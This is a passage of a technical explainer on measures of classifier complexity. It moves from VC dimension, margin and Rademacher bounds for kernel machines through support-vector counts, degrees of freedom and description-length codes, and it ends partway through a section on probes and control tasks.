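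Capacity in the original sense can't explain why this method works. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), depends on the distance between two inputs and a chosen width σ. Its kernel matrix K is invertible for any set of distinct inputs, so the coefficients a = K⁻¹y reproduce any labels y exactly. The family therefore shatters every finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

A required margin makes the capacity finite again. Suppose m points lie within a distance R of the origin in feature space, and that for every labelling of them some w of length 1 separates the classes with a margin of at least γ. For a given labelling, adding up the m margins gives

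mγ ≤ w·Σ yᵢφ(xᵢ) ≤ ‖Σ yᵢφ(xᵢ)‖,

where φ(x) is the feature vector. If coin tosses choose the labels, the cross terms cancel on average, and the squared length on the right averages Σ‖φ(xᵢ)‖², which is at most mR². Some labelling is no longer than this average, so m²γ² ≤ mR² and

m ≤ R²/γ².

The bound does not depend on the number of features. Under the Gaussian kernel, every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, so R = 1. Boundaries with a margin of 0.1 can then shatter at most 100 points, even though the feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

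The same cancellation gives the Rademacher complexity. Among functions with norm at most B, the one that best fits the coin tosses has a weight vector pointing along Σ σᵢφ(xᵢ), which gives

R̂ ≤ B·√trace(K) / n.

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries k(xᵢ, xᵢ). For a Gaussian kernel each entry is 1, so the trace equals n and the bound becomes B/√n. With B = 10, this is 0.32 for 1,000 examples and 0.10 for 10,000. A norm of 10 corresponds to a margin of 0.1, so R²/γ² is again 100, and it replaces the VC dimension in the older bounds. The trace counts every direction in feature space in full, whereas the effective dimension of kernel ridge regression gives less weight to directions that the ridge penalty suppresses.

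Bartlett and Mendelson's bound for kernel classifiers turns this into a guarantee about errors, but a loose one. It penalizes every training example that scores below 1 on the correct side, then adds 4B·√trace(K)/n and a term for an unlucky sample. With B = 10 and 95 percent confidence, the two added terms total 53 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 5.3 for a million. The analyst also has to fix B before seeing the data or add a further penalty for choosing it afterwards.

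### What the number of support vectors means

An SVM offers a second measure of complexity that requires only counting. In leave-one-out testing, the analyst removes one example, retrains on the rest, checks the prediction for the missing example, and repeats this for every example. Chapelle and Vapnik describe the resulting error rate as an almost unbiased estimate of error on new data. The slight bias arises because each classifier trains on one fewer example.

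Retraining a thousand times is unnecessary for an upper limit. An example with zero weight contributes nothing to the solution, and the conditions that make the other weights optimal don't involve it. If the penalty keeps the same strength relative to each example's loss, removing that example leaves the classifier unchanged. The classifier already had the example on the correct side, beyond or on the margin, so it still gets it right. Only support vectors can produce errors, and therefore

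leave-one-out error ≤ number of support vectors / n.

An SVM trained on 1,000 examples with 40 support vectors has a leave-one-out error of at most 4 percent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* combines this limit with a margin limit for separable data. The number of leave-one-out errors is at most the smaller of the support-vector count and D²/γ², where D is the diameter of a ball containing all the feature vectors and γ is the margin. With a diameter of 2 and a margin of 0.1, the margin limit is 400 errors in 1,000, or 40 percent, which is ten times looser than the limit from the support-vector count.

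Both limits can be far too high, since removing a support vector often does no harm. *Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines* (Vapnik and Chapelle, 2000) improved on them with the "span", the distance from a support vector to a set of constrained combinations of the others. When this distance is small, the others can nearly reproduce the vector, so removing it does little harm. The span is always smaller than the diameter of the smallest ball around the support vectors, and in the paper's experiments it predicted test error very accurately.

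The number of support vectors may not be a reliable measure of how intricate the boundary is, although a wavy boundary needs many examples to hold it in place. In *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, Steinwart (2003) proved lower limits on this number for large samples, then sharpened them in a companion paper subtitled *Some Asymptotically Sharp Bounds*. For the standard SVM with a Gaussian kernel, the share of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. The result assumes that the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows and that the data meet some conditions.

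The factor of two comes from the hinge loss. Suppose the true boundary is a straight line but 10 percent of the labels are flipped at random. The best scores under the hinge loss are +1 on one side and −1 on the other. A correctly labelled example then has a loss of 0 and a flipped one has a loss of 2, so the average loss is 0.20. In the SVM's optimization problem each example has a weight between 0 and 1/n, and at the solution these weights add up to at least the average hinge loss. Because no weight exceeds 1/n, a total of 0.20 requires at least 0.20n support vectors. With 1,000 examples, the SVM needs roughly 200 support vectors for a boundary that two points could describe. The leave-one-out limit is then about 20 percent, although the error against the noisy labels could be as low as 10 percent and the error against the true labels could be zero.

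The number of support vectors also depends on the loss function. In this example, the share of training examples that become support vectors tends to 100 percent if the SVM squares the hinge loss, because every region contains some noise. The same happens with a least-squares loss, which makes nearly every example a support vector even without noise. A kernel too rigid to match the boundary between the classes can also raise the count. The lowest hinge loss it can reach is generally above twice the Bayes risk, and more examples become support vectors because the function is too simple. A low count guarantees a low leave-one-out error, but a high count could come from noise, a poor kernel, the loss function or a complicated boundary.

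### Kernel classifiers that fit noise

Label noise makes the norm an even less reliable measure of complexity. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) trained kernel classifiers on six real and two artificial datasets until the classifiers reproduced every training label, including wrong ones, and found that they still predicted well. Their method picks the function with the smallest norm among the infinitely many in the kernel's space that fit the data exactly.

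Stopping training early, which acts like a penalty on the norm, brought little or no benefit. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a Gaussian kernel classifier that fit the training data exactly had a test error of 1.24 percent, compared with 1.21 percent at the best reported stopping point.

The experiments with noisy labels are more informative because the right answer is known. In one artificial dataset, two well-separated classes differed in only one of 50 features. Randomizing 1 percent of the labels increased the norm more than tenfold, but the test error stayed at about 1 percent, close to the best possible. The classifier fitted the wrong labels with sharp local changes in its score that hardly affected other inputs.

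Their results for MNIST show how much harm the noise did. They trained on 15,000 images and replaced 10 percent of the labels, in both the training and test data, with random digits. A random digit is wrong nine times in ten, so even a perfect classifier would show an error of 9 percent. The last column of the table estimates what each method would score on the noisy test labels if the noise in the training labels did no harm.

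| Method | Error without noise (%) | Error with noise (%) | Expected if training noise were harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, exact fit | 2.07 | 12.16 | 10.9 |
| Laplacian kernel, exact fit | 2.39 | 11.41 | 11.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.60 | 21.21 | 13.1 |
| Majority of five neighbours | 4.32 | 13.06 | 12.9 |

The Gaussian kernel lost about 1.3 points from fitting the noise. The Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is smooth, lost about 0.3. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image, also fits the training data exactly, and it lost 8 points. A classifier can therefore fit its training data exactly and still predict well, but an exact fit doesn't ensure good prediction.

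Belkin and colleagues also proved that the norm has to grow under these conditions. If the labels contain noise, then with high probability any function in a Gaussian kernel's space that classifies all n training examples correctly, a fixed share of them by a fixed margin, has a norm above

A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

where d is the number of input dimensions and A and B are positive constants (this B is unrelated to the earlier limit on the norm). Most kernel bounds divide a power of the norm by a power of n. The norm eventually outgrows any power of n, so these bounds become worse with more data while the classifier doesn't. The theorem is weaker than it looks in high dimensions, though. With 50 features, n^(1/d) is only 1.20 for 10,000 examples and 1.32 for a million. For realistic samples, the better evidence is the growth in the norm that the researchers measured. Steinwart had already reached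 a similar verdict on SVMs, concluding that with noisy labels many margin-based bounds predict poorly for both small and large samples.

The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels had similar test errors on most of the datasets, but they differed greatly in how quickly they fit random labels. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel needed 4 passes through the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian needed 20 and 873. If capacity were judged by how easily a method memorizes noise, the Laplacian kernel would therefore count as far more complex.

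Zhang and colleagues give another example against the norm. A kernel solution for MNIST with a norm of about 220 had a test error of 1.2 percent. After they transformed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 percent. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wavelets also change the feature vectors. The Rademacher bound multiplies the norm by the size of those vectors, so a larger norm doesn't by itself mean a larger bound.

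Later theoretical work limits the conclusions that can be drawn from these experiments. Rakhlin and Zhai, in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2019), proved that smallest-norm exact fits with a Laplacian kernel don't approach the best possible error if the number of dimensions stays fixed as the data grow. Mallinar and colleagues, in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), classified the Laplacian kernel as a method for which fitting noise does limited damage, and the Gaussian as one that eventually fails. Koehler and colleagues, in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), derived a norm-based bound for exact fits in linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and it is tight enough to explain near-optimal prediction. Belkin and colleagues had doubted that a complexity bound with such tight constants existed. The 2021 bound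 has them, but only in a special case that doesn't include the classifiers in their experiments.

Even on the sceptical reading, a smaller norm can be a sensible reason to prefer one exact fit to another when the kernel and training data are fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that exact fits that predict badly are easy to construct, and that these fits have norms much larger than the minimum. But the experiments discredit using the norm's absolute value to forecast test error, or to compare classifiers trained on labels with different amounts of noise.

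### One family, one score

Suppose classifiers A, B and C all come from the family defined by the kernel (1 + x·z)³ on four bits. This family contains every weighted sum of a constant and the products of up to three bits, so it has 15 adjustable terms and a VC dimension of 15. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are both properties of the family, so they are the same for A, B and C. Guarantees based on them hold for every member in advance and therefore can't distinguish one classifier from another.

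The norm does distinguish some of them. For bits written as −1 and +1, multiplying out the kernel gives single bits a coefficient of 13 and three-way products a coefficient of 6. The squared norm of a function equal to one of these terms is the reciprocal of that term's coefficient. For every input, R² = k(x, x) = 125. The last row of the table is the classifier that an SVM with this kernel would learn from the four inputs that occur.

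| Classifier | VC dimension of the family | Norm | R²/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = x1 | 15 | 0.28 | 9.6 |
| B = x2 | 15 | 0.28 | 9.6 |
| C = x1·x3·x4 | 15 | 0.41 | 20.8 |
| SVM solution | 15 | 0.16 | 3.3 |

The SVM returns none of the three. Its score is (13x1 + 13x2 + 6x1x3x4 + 6x2x3x4)/38, which has the same sign as x1 when x1 and x2 match and is zero when they differ. Splitting the weight between the two copies gives a wider margin than relying on either one.

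A and B still have the same norm. The earlier change of coordinates, in which the experimenter records y = x1 XOR x3 XOR x4 in place of x1, swaps the norms of A and C.

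## Sensitivity to the training labels

Statisticians also measure a method's complexity by training it, altering the labels slightly, training it again and comparing the fitted values, which are the scores the method gives to its own training inputs. The method is simple in this sense if the fitted values barely change, however large its family, and complex if they follow every change in the labels. The unit is degrees of freedom, an equivalent number of free parameters. Bradley Efron developed the idea in the 1980s. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani applied it to smoothing methods in 1990, and Jianming Ye extended it in 1998 to any procedure that turns labels into fitted values.

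### Covariance between labels and fitted values

Keep the n training inputs fixed and suppose that each label yᵢ is a mean μᵢ plus independent random noise with variance σ². Write ŷᵢ for the fitted value of example i. The degrees of freedom are

df = (1/σ²)·Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ).

The covariance is over hypothetical repetitions of training, each with the same inputs but new noise in the labels. A method that ignores its labels has 0 degrees of freedom. A method that reproduces every label has n, because each covariance is then σ². Linear regression on p linearly independent features has p.

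Efron proved that this quantity determines how far training error understates the error on fresh labels. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give a short proof. Let yᵢ* be a second label for the same input, with new noise. Measuring both errors from the mean μᵢ gives

E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − 2·Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ).

The new noise had no influence on ŷᵢ, so the first line has no covariance term. The old noise did influence it, and that lowers the training error. Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the examples gives

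expected gap in mean squared error = 2σ²·df / n.

Suppose a method has 50 degrees of freedom on 1,000 examples, with labels coded 0 and 1 that are wrong 10 percent of the time. The noise variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the gap is 0.009.

The formula holds for any method, but its gap is defined more narrowly than the earlier generalization gap, because only the labels are new. It is also measured in squared error rather than the share of wrong predictions, although Efron later derived similar results for other losses.

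### Nearest neighbours and kernel ridge regression

In a linear smoother, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the training labels, ŷ = Sy, where the weights in S depend only on the inputs. The covariance of ŷᵢ with yᵢ is then σ²Sᵢᵢ, where Sᵢᵢ is the weight of yᵢ in its own fitted value. The degrees of freedom are therefore the sum of these diagonal weights, which is the trace of S.

The k-nearest-neighbour method predicts by averaging the labels of the k closest training examples. Each training example is its own closest neighbour, so its label has weight 1/k in its own prediction. Summing these weights over all n examples gives n/k degrees of freedom. With 1,000 examples, that is 1,000 for k = 1, 200 for k = 5 and 1 for k = 1,000. The degrees of freedom fall as k grows, even though the method has no adjustable parameters to count.

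Kernel ridge regression replaces the hinge loss of the SVM with squared error. It minimizes

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²,

and its fitted values are K(K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix and I is the identity matrix. It becomes a classifier when the analyst applies a threshold to the score.

Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of scores across the training examples. If the labels equal an eigenvector with eigenvalue e, the method returns the same pattern multiplied by e/(e + λ). Other labels are a mixture of these patterns, and the method shrinks each part by its own factor. The sum of these factors is the trace, also called the effective dimension. The table shows the calculation for four training examples.

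| Eigenvalue | Share kept at λ = 1 | Share kept at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Effective dimension | 2.49 | 1.51 |

The effective dimension is a fractional count of directions. A direction counts almost fully if its eigenvalue is far above λ, half if it equals λ, and hardly at all if it is far below λ. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many directions in feature space, but if most of its eigenvalues are tiny, a moderate penalty leaves only a few directions in use. *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (Kaufman and Rosset, 2013) gives the same sum for ordinary ridge regression, with the squared singular values of the feature table as the eigenvalues.

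For a fixed λ, the effective dimension depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for real labels and random ones. The gap formula also contains the noise variance, so it can still predict different gaps for the two. This avoids the objection that Zhang and colleagues raised against capacity, that a single number can't account for two very different gaps. For 0/1 labels, fair coin tosses have a variance of 0.25, while labels that are wrong 1 percent of the time have a variance of about 0.01. The formula therefore predicts a gap about 25 times larger for the coin tosses.

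The measure cannot distinguish between exact fits, because any method that reproduces all its training labels has n degrees of freedom. In the noisy MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues, the two kernels and the nearest-neighbour rule therefore have the same count, although fitting the noise harmed the nearest-neighbour rule far more. All exact fits do equally badly on fresh labels at the training inputs, however they behave between those inputs. Curth and colleagues later addressed this limitation with a parameter count for new inputs.

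### Ye's perturbation algorithm

Support vector machines, decision trees and neural networks have no fixed smoothing matrix, so Ye's generalized degrees of freedom replace the trace of that matrix with a sum of sensitivities. The sensitivity of example i is the rate at which its expected fitted value changes as the mean of its label changes. For normally distributed noise, this equals the covariance between the fitted value and the label divided by σ², so Ye's definition agrees with the covariance definition.

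Hauenstein, Dormann and Wood (2016), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom*, describe how to estimate the sum:

1. Add a small random number to every training label.
2. Retrain the method and record the fitted values.
3. Repeat many times with new random numbers.
4. For each example, fit a straight line to its fitted values plotted against its altered labels. The slope is the example's sensitivity.
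5. Add up the slopes.

The procedure only requires retraining the model, so it works for software whose internals nobody can inspect. On simulated data with normal noise, Hauenstein and colleagues recovered the parameter count of a linear model exactly. For random forests, however, their estimates centred on zero. They attribute this to the forest's own randomness outweighing the effect of the altered labels. A forest's predictions almost certainly depend on its training labels, so this result looks more like a failure of the estimate than a property of the forest.

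### Flipping yes/no labels

A yes/no label can't change by a small amount, so Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip a few labels at a time. In most of their experiments they flip a random 10 percent, retrain the network, restore the labels and flip a different 10 percent, until they have flipped every label once. They make 100 such passes and then compute the slopes as Ye did. One estimate for 200 examples takes 1,000 training runs.

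The researchers first simulated datasets of 200 examples whose labels were 1 with probability 0.3 regardless of the inputs, so the networks had no real relationship to learn. The networks had one hidden layer of 2, 5 or 10 units and took 2, 4 or 8 inputs, which were yes/no, continuous or a mixture. The researchers also varied weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, and repeated each setting on 100 datasets.

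They compared the results with an estimate from cross-validation. The log-likelihood of a set of labels is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the network gave them. Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a standard formula for comparing models, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, so the drop in log-likelihood from the training data to held-out data serves as an effective number of parameters. The table shows some of the results for the weakest decay, 0.01.

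| Inputs | Hidden units | Weights | Generalized degrees of freedom | Cross-validation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes/no | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 yes/no | 10 | 61 | 15.1 | 18.8 |
| 8 yes/no | 10 | 101 | 124 | 272 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36 | 56 |
| 8 continuous | 5 | 51 | 99 | 228 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178 | 404 |

In the rows for yes/no inputs, the number of distinct inputs limits the degrees of freedom. Two bits allow only four distinct inputs, and a network that learns the average label at each has 4 degrees of freedom, however many weights it has. Four bits allow 16. Eight bits allow 256, of which 200 random examples would cover about 139. The estimates of 3.7, 15.1 and 124 are a little below the limits of 4, 16 and 139. With continuous inputs every example is distinct, so an exact fit would have 200 degrees of freedom. The largest network's estimate is 178, which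 means that it follows almost every flip. Raising the decay to 0.1 reduces the estimate to 116.

The cross-validation estimates varied much more. For the largest network with continuous inputs, their standard error was 57, compared with about 1 for the generalized degrees of freedom. Zhou and Landsittel conclude that generalized degrees of freedom are more robust, because cross-validation estimates of this kind require a model that describes the data adequately.

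Their analysis of 189 births gives reason to doubt that the steadier measure is more useful. A network with ten hidden units and a decay of 0.01 was trained to predict low birth weight. When it used only the mother's weight and her history of premature labour, the two measures were close, at 9.3 and 8.8. With all eight predictors, the generalized degrees of freedom were 125 and the cross-validation estimate was 270. This network's total loss on held-out cases (the negative log-likelihood) was 293, far worse than the 117 of a model that gave every mother the same probability. Its training loss was therefore 23 (293 minus 270). Adding the 125 degrees of freedom to that, as AIC would, predicts a held-out loss of only 148. The network overfitted about twice as badly as its degrees of freedom suggested, perhaps because log-likelihood penalizes a confident wrong probability far more than squared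 error does. Cross-validation also trains on 10 percent fewer cases, which accounts for some of the difference.

In further simulations, the researchers compared labels generated by a randomly weighted network with labels assigned by coin toss, keeping the trained network's size and the input distribution the same. With 1,000 examples, ten inputs, ten hidden units and the weakest decay, the generalized degrees of freedom were about 102 higher for the labels with a real pattern. A network's degrees of freedom therefore depend on the training labels, unlike a linear smoother's.

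Hauenstein and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. On simulated yes/no data and on records of sperm whales around Antarctica, they found that the estimates varied with the number of labels they flipped at once, sometimes by a factor of two. They preferred cross-validation as faster and more robust. Zhou and Landsittel found almost no such variation when they flipped between 1 and 20 of 200 labels, but they ran that check on labels that were pure noise. Their check therefore couldn't show the effect of weakening a real pattern, which flipping labels can do in data like the whale records. Hauenstein and colleagues also tried flipping far more labels. The results may therefore conflict less than the conclusions do.

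### An earlier result for deep networks

Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, changed the labels very slightly instead of flipping them. They wrote each label as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then added random numbers about 100,000 times smaller than the 1. After retraining, they multiplied each change in a predicted probability by the random number added to the matching label entry, summed the products and rescaled the total. Because they reused the same starting weights and order of examples, they needed only one extra training run. The older "randomized trace" method for large smoothing matrices, which *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* (2013) describes, works on the same principle.

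A small network trained on the XOR of two bits had 9 weights but only 4 degrees of freedom. Gao and Jojic attribute this to symmetries that tie the weights together. A simpler explanation is that two bits have only four combinations, so a network fitting average labels can have at most 4 degrees of freedom. On artificial data with 5,000 examples, they found roughly one degree of freedom for every 100 weights. Deeper networks had fewer degrees of freedom than shallow ones with the same number of weights, and weight decay reduced the number sharply.

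Gao and Jojic then replaced the parameter count in AIC with degrees of freedom. Across networks of different shapes, the resulting score had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with cross-validation error on each of three datasets. AIC with the number of weights had correlations between −0.67 and −0.95, so it tended to rank worse networks above better ones. This is good evidence against counting weights but weaker evidence for using degrees of freedom. On CIFAR-10, the score ranged from roughly 100,000 to 200,000, while the correction for degrees of freedom was at most about 6,000. Training error alone might have ranked the networks almost as well, but they don't report that comparison.

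### The "flawed metaphor" objection

Janson and colleagues argue, in a paper subtitled "A Flawed Metaphor", that degrees of freedom can be a badly wrong measure of a model's size, even though the name encourages people to treat it as one.

One of their examples has two observations, each with a mean of 10,000 and a noise variance of 1. A model with one parameter for each observation fits both exactly and has 2 degrees of freedom. A restricted version can have only one nonzero parameter, chosen to give the better fit, so it reproduces the larger observation and fits the other as zero. In simulations, the restricted model had about 5,630 degrees of freedom, though most people would guess between 1 and 2 because it has one parameter and a choice between two places to put it.

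The count is high because a small amount of noise decides which fitted value is near 10,000 and which is zero. If m is the larger of the two noise terms, the sum of the covariances is the average of m(10,000 + m). The mean of m is 0.564 and the mean of m² is 1, which gives 5,643. Increasing the mean of the observations increases the count without limit. Janson and colleagues proved that a similar case exists for every least-squares method restricted to a non-convex set, which is a set where a point between two members can lie outside the set. The functions that a network of fixed size can compute usually form such a set. A count of 178 for a network with 101 weights therefore need not be an estimation error.

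Degrees of freedom can also fall as a model becomes more flexible. In another example from Janson and colleagues, a method used 50 observations to choose the best subset of a given size from 15 features. Several smaller subset sizes had more degrees of freedom than the full model, which had exactly 15. They say they tried a few random datasets before finding one with a substantial reversal. Kaufman and Rosset found a reversal in the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets some of them to zero. With three features, a stronger penalty produced more degrees of freedom than a weaker one.

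In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014), Ryan Tibshirani attributes the excess to the search for features. In a simulation with ten features, choosing the best subset gave models with slightly fewer than three features on average but about nine degrees of freedom. He calls the difference "search degrees of freedom". The lasso also searches, but it shrinks the weights of the features it selects, and the two effects cancel. With normal noise and a fixed penalty, its degrees of freedom equal the average number of selected features. The effect of searching also depends on how the analyst limits the subset. *Excess Optimism* (2016) proves that with a fixed penalty per feature, the total degrees of freedom can't exceed 3.29 times the number of available features. The unlimited growth occurs when the analyst fixes the subset size instead.

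The link between degrees of freedom and the gap between training error and error on fresh labels holds even in the extreme example. The restricted model's expected training error is about 100 million, because it entirely misses one observation with a value of about 10,000. Its expected error on fresh labels is higher by 11,286, twice the 5,643 degrees of freedom, as the formula requires. This gap is large relative to the noise variance but only about 0.01 percent of the error. But a large number of degrees of freedom does not imply that the model is large or flexible.

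The reversal also does not occur in kernel ridge regression. Kaufman and Rosset proved that for linear smoothers with a symmetric smoothing matrix, a stronger penalty never increases the degrees of freedom. They also show that where reversals do occur, they can help an analyst rule out penalties. If a stronger penalty raises both training error and degrees of freedom, it must also raise the expected error on fresh labels, so the analyst can discard that penalty.

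Sudden jumps between solutions also affect the choice of estimation method. In Tibshirani's simulation, a tiny change to the labels would almost never change the selected features, so adding up the responses to tiny changes would give about 3 degrees of freedom instead of 9. Gao and Jojic's small perturbations could miss similar jumps in a network, while Zhou and Landsittel's label flips are large enough to cause them. This may partly explain why Gao and Jojic found far fewer degrees of freedom than weights, while Zhou and Landsittel often found more. The studies also differed in network size, number of examples and labels.

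### The same count for different features

Degrees of freedom describe a procedure applied to a dataset, so the same classifier can have different degrees of freedom depending on the procedure that produced it. In the four-bit example, with bits written as −1 and +1, suppose three procedures each fit one coefficient by least squares. The first multiplies x1 by its coefficient, the second x2, and the third x1·x3·x4. Trained on the four inputs that occur, they return A, B and C respectively, and each has 1 degree of freedom. A procedure that ignores the labels and always outputs x1 also returns A, but has 0 degrees of freedom.

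For any choice of labels, the three fitted procedures give the same fitted values as each other on these four inputs, even though they rely on different features. The directions in the effective dimension don't identify which features a procedure relies on either, because each direction is a pattern across training examples rather than a feature.

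## Description length and the volume of equivalent weights

A classifier's complexity can also be measured as the length in bits of its shortest description, regardless of its family or the procedure that produced it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No algorithm can compute that length in general. Jorma Rissanen's practical version, the minimum description length (MDL) principle of 1978, is to fix a code in advance and choose the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the description of the model itself.

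A classifier's measured complexity depends on the code used to describe it. In the four-bit example, A, B and C each output the parity of some subset of the bits: x1 alone, x2 alone, and x1, x3 and x4 together. One code lists the variables in the subset, using two bits to name each variable and a third to say whether the list stops there. A and B then take 3 bits each, and C takes 9. A second code numbers all 16 subsets and sends the number, so each classifier takes 4 bits. If the inputs recorded y = x1 XOR x3 XOR x4 in place of x1, the first code would use 9 bits for A and 3 for C.

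The lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same object in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference is negligible for a description of a million bits, but the bound doesn't help with A and C because any translator is far longer than 9 bits.

### The Occam bound

A short description brings a guarantee about error on new data. The earlier correction for choosing among several finished classifiers divided the failure probability δ equally between them. The Occam bound divides it unequally and gives more to classifiers with short descriptions. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−L(f)), where L(f) is the length of classifier f in bits, add up to at most 1. Each classifier can therefore have the share δ·2^(−L(f)). Putting that share into the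 one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the code satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(L(f)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.6 percentage points for 3 bits, 1.7 for 4 bits and 2.1 for 9 bits. The choice between the two codes therefore hardly affects the guarantee, provided the analyst makes it before seeing the data. A description of 1,000 bits adds 18.7 points. The term is below 50 points only if the description uses fewer than about 0.72 bits per training example, but a network with a million 32-bit weights uses 3,200 bits per example.

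The description length L(f) can differ between classifiers in the same family, while VC dimension has one value for the whole family. But a long description is weak evidence that a classifier is complex, since a better code might shorten it, and bounds based on compression can be unreliable when researchers compare real networks.

### Sending the labels

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measures how much image networks compress their training labels. In its setup, Alice knows the inputs and labels and sends the labels to Bob, who knows only the inputs. If both have the same model, a label that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. A probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6. The total over the dataset is the cross-entropy loss that classifiers usually minimize in training.

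But Bob doesn't have the trained model. In a two-part code, Alice first sends the weights, then the labels encoded using those weights. A variational code saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as needed to encode the labels.

The prequential code sends the labels without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training recipe and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels with a uniform code, which treats all classes as equally likely. Both then train the same network on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Alice has sent the whole dataset's labels. Bob then has all the labels and a network trained on nearly all of them.

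The table gives the results for the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR10, in thousands of bits, with test accuracy in brackets. The figures for the three codes marked "more than" cover only the weights.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 (10%) | 166 (10%) |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | more than 8,600 (98.4%) | more than 428,000 (92.9%) |
| Two-part, compressed network | more than 400 (98.4%) | more than 14,000 (93.3%) |
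| Two-part, few adjustable directions | more than 9.28 (90%) | more than 92.8 (70%) |
| Variational | 22.2 (98.2%) | 89.0 (66.5%) |
| Prequential | 4.10 (99.5%) | 45.3 (93.3%) |

Sending the weights of an ordinary network takes far more bits than sending the labels without any model, even after engineers have compressed the network for use on phones. For MNIST, the prequential code needs a fiftieth of the bits that the uniform code needs. The comparison varies the network as well as the code, because Blier and Ollivier based the two-part figures on results in other publications and picked the network that compressed best for each of the variational and prequential codes. The variational code favoured small networks that predicted less well.

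No code can shorten more than one in 1,024 random label sequences by ten bits or more, because there are too few short codewords. A network that reproduces 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, therefore almost always needs about 166,000 bits to describe, whatever the code. Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on MNIST by minimizing the variational code length. With true labels, the total length fell below that of the uniform code, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, it settled at the length of the uniform code, and the weights held no information. Description length thus gives the same architecture different values for real and random labels, which no measure of capacity can do.

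The prequential code is short for a learner that finds the pattern early. Suppose 1,000 yes/no labels take 1 bit each for the first 100, 0.5 bits each for the next 100 and 0.1 bits each for the rest, for a total of 230 bits. If the final network could encode all 1,000 labels at 0.1 bits each, that would take 100 bits, leaving 130 as an estimate of the length of the network's description. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, those 130 bits are the area between the curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) both use this estimate, which the second paper calls a heuristic.

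*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supplies some of the missing justification by proving that a similar excess, the prequential regret, is an upper bound on a code length for the trained weights. That code gives short descriptions to weights that the training algorithm tends to produce from the given inputs. The 130 bits therefore describe the network relative to how it learned. A procedure that always outputs x1 would need no bits to send the four-bit labels, while a network that had to discover A from examples would need bits for every label it had to guess while learning.

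### Probes and control tasks

Accuracy is especially misleading for probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a larger network's activations, the numbers that network computes internally. Activations usually also identify the word itself, so a flexible probe can memorize a part of speech for each word without using any grammatical information in the activations. Researchers still often take a probe's high accuracy as evidence that the network represents the property.

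In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a control task for part-of-speech tagging by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. If "dog" gets the tag "adverb", it has that tag in every sentence. The probe can learn this control task only by memorizing words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 39,832 sentences.

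| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

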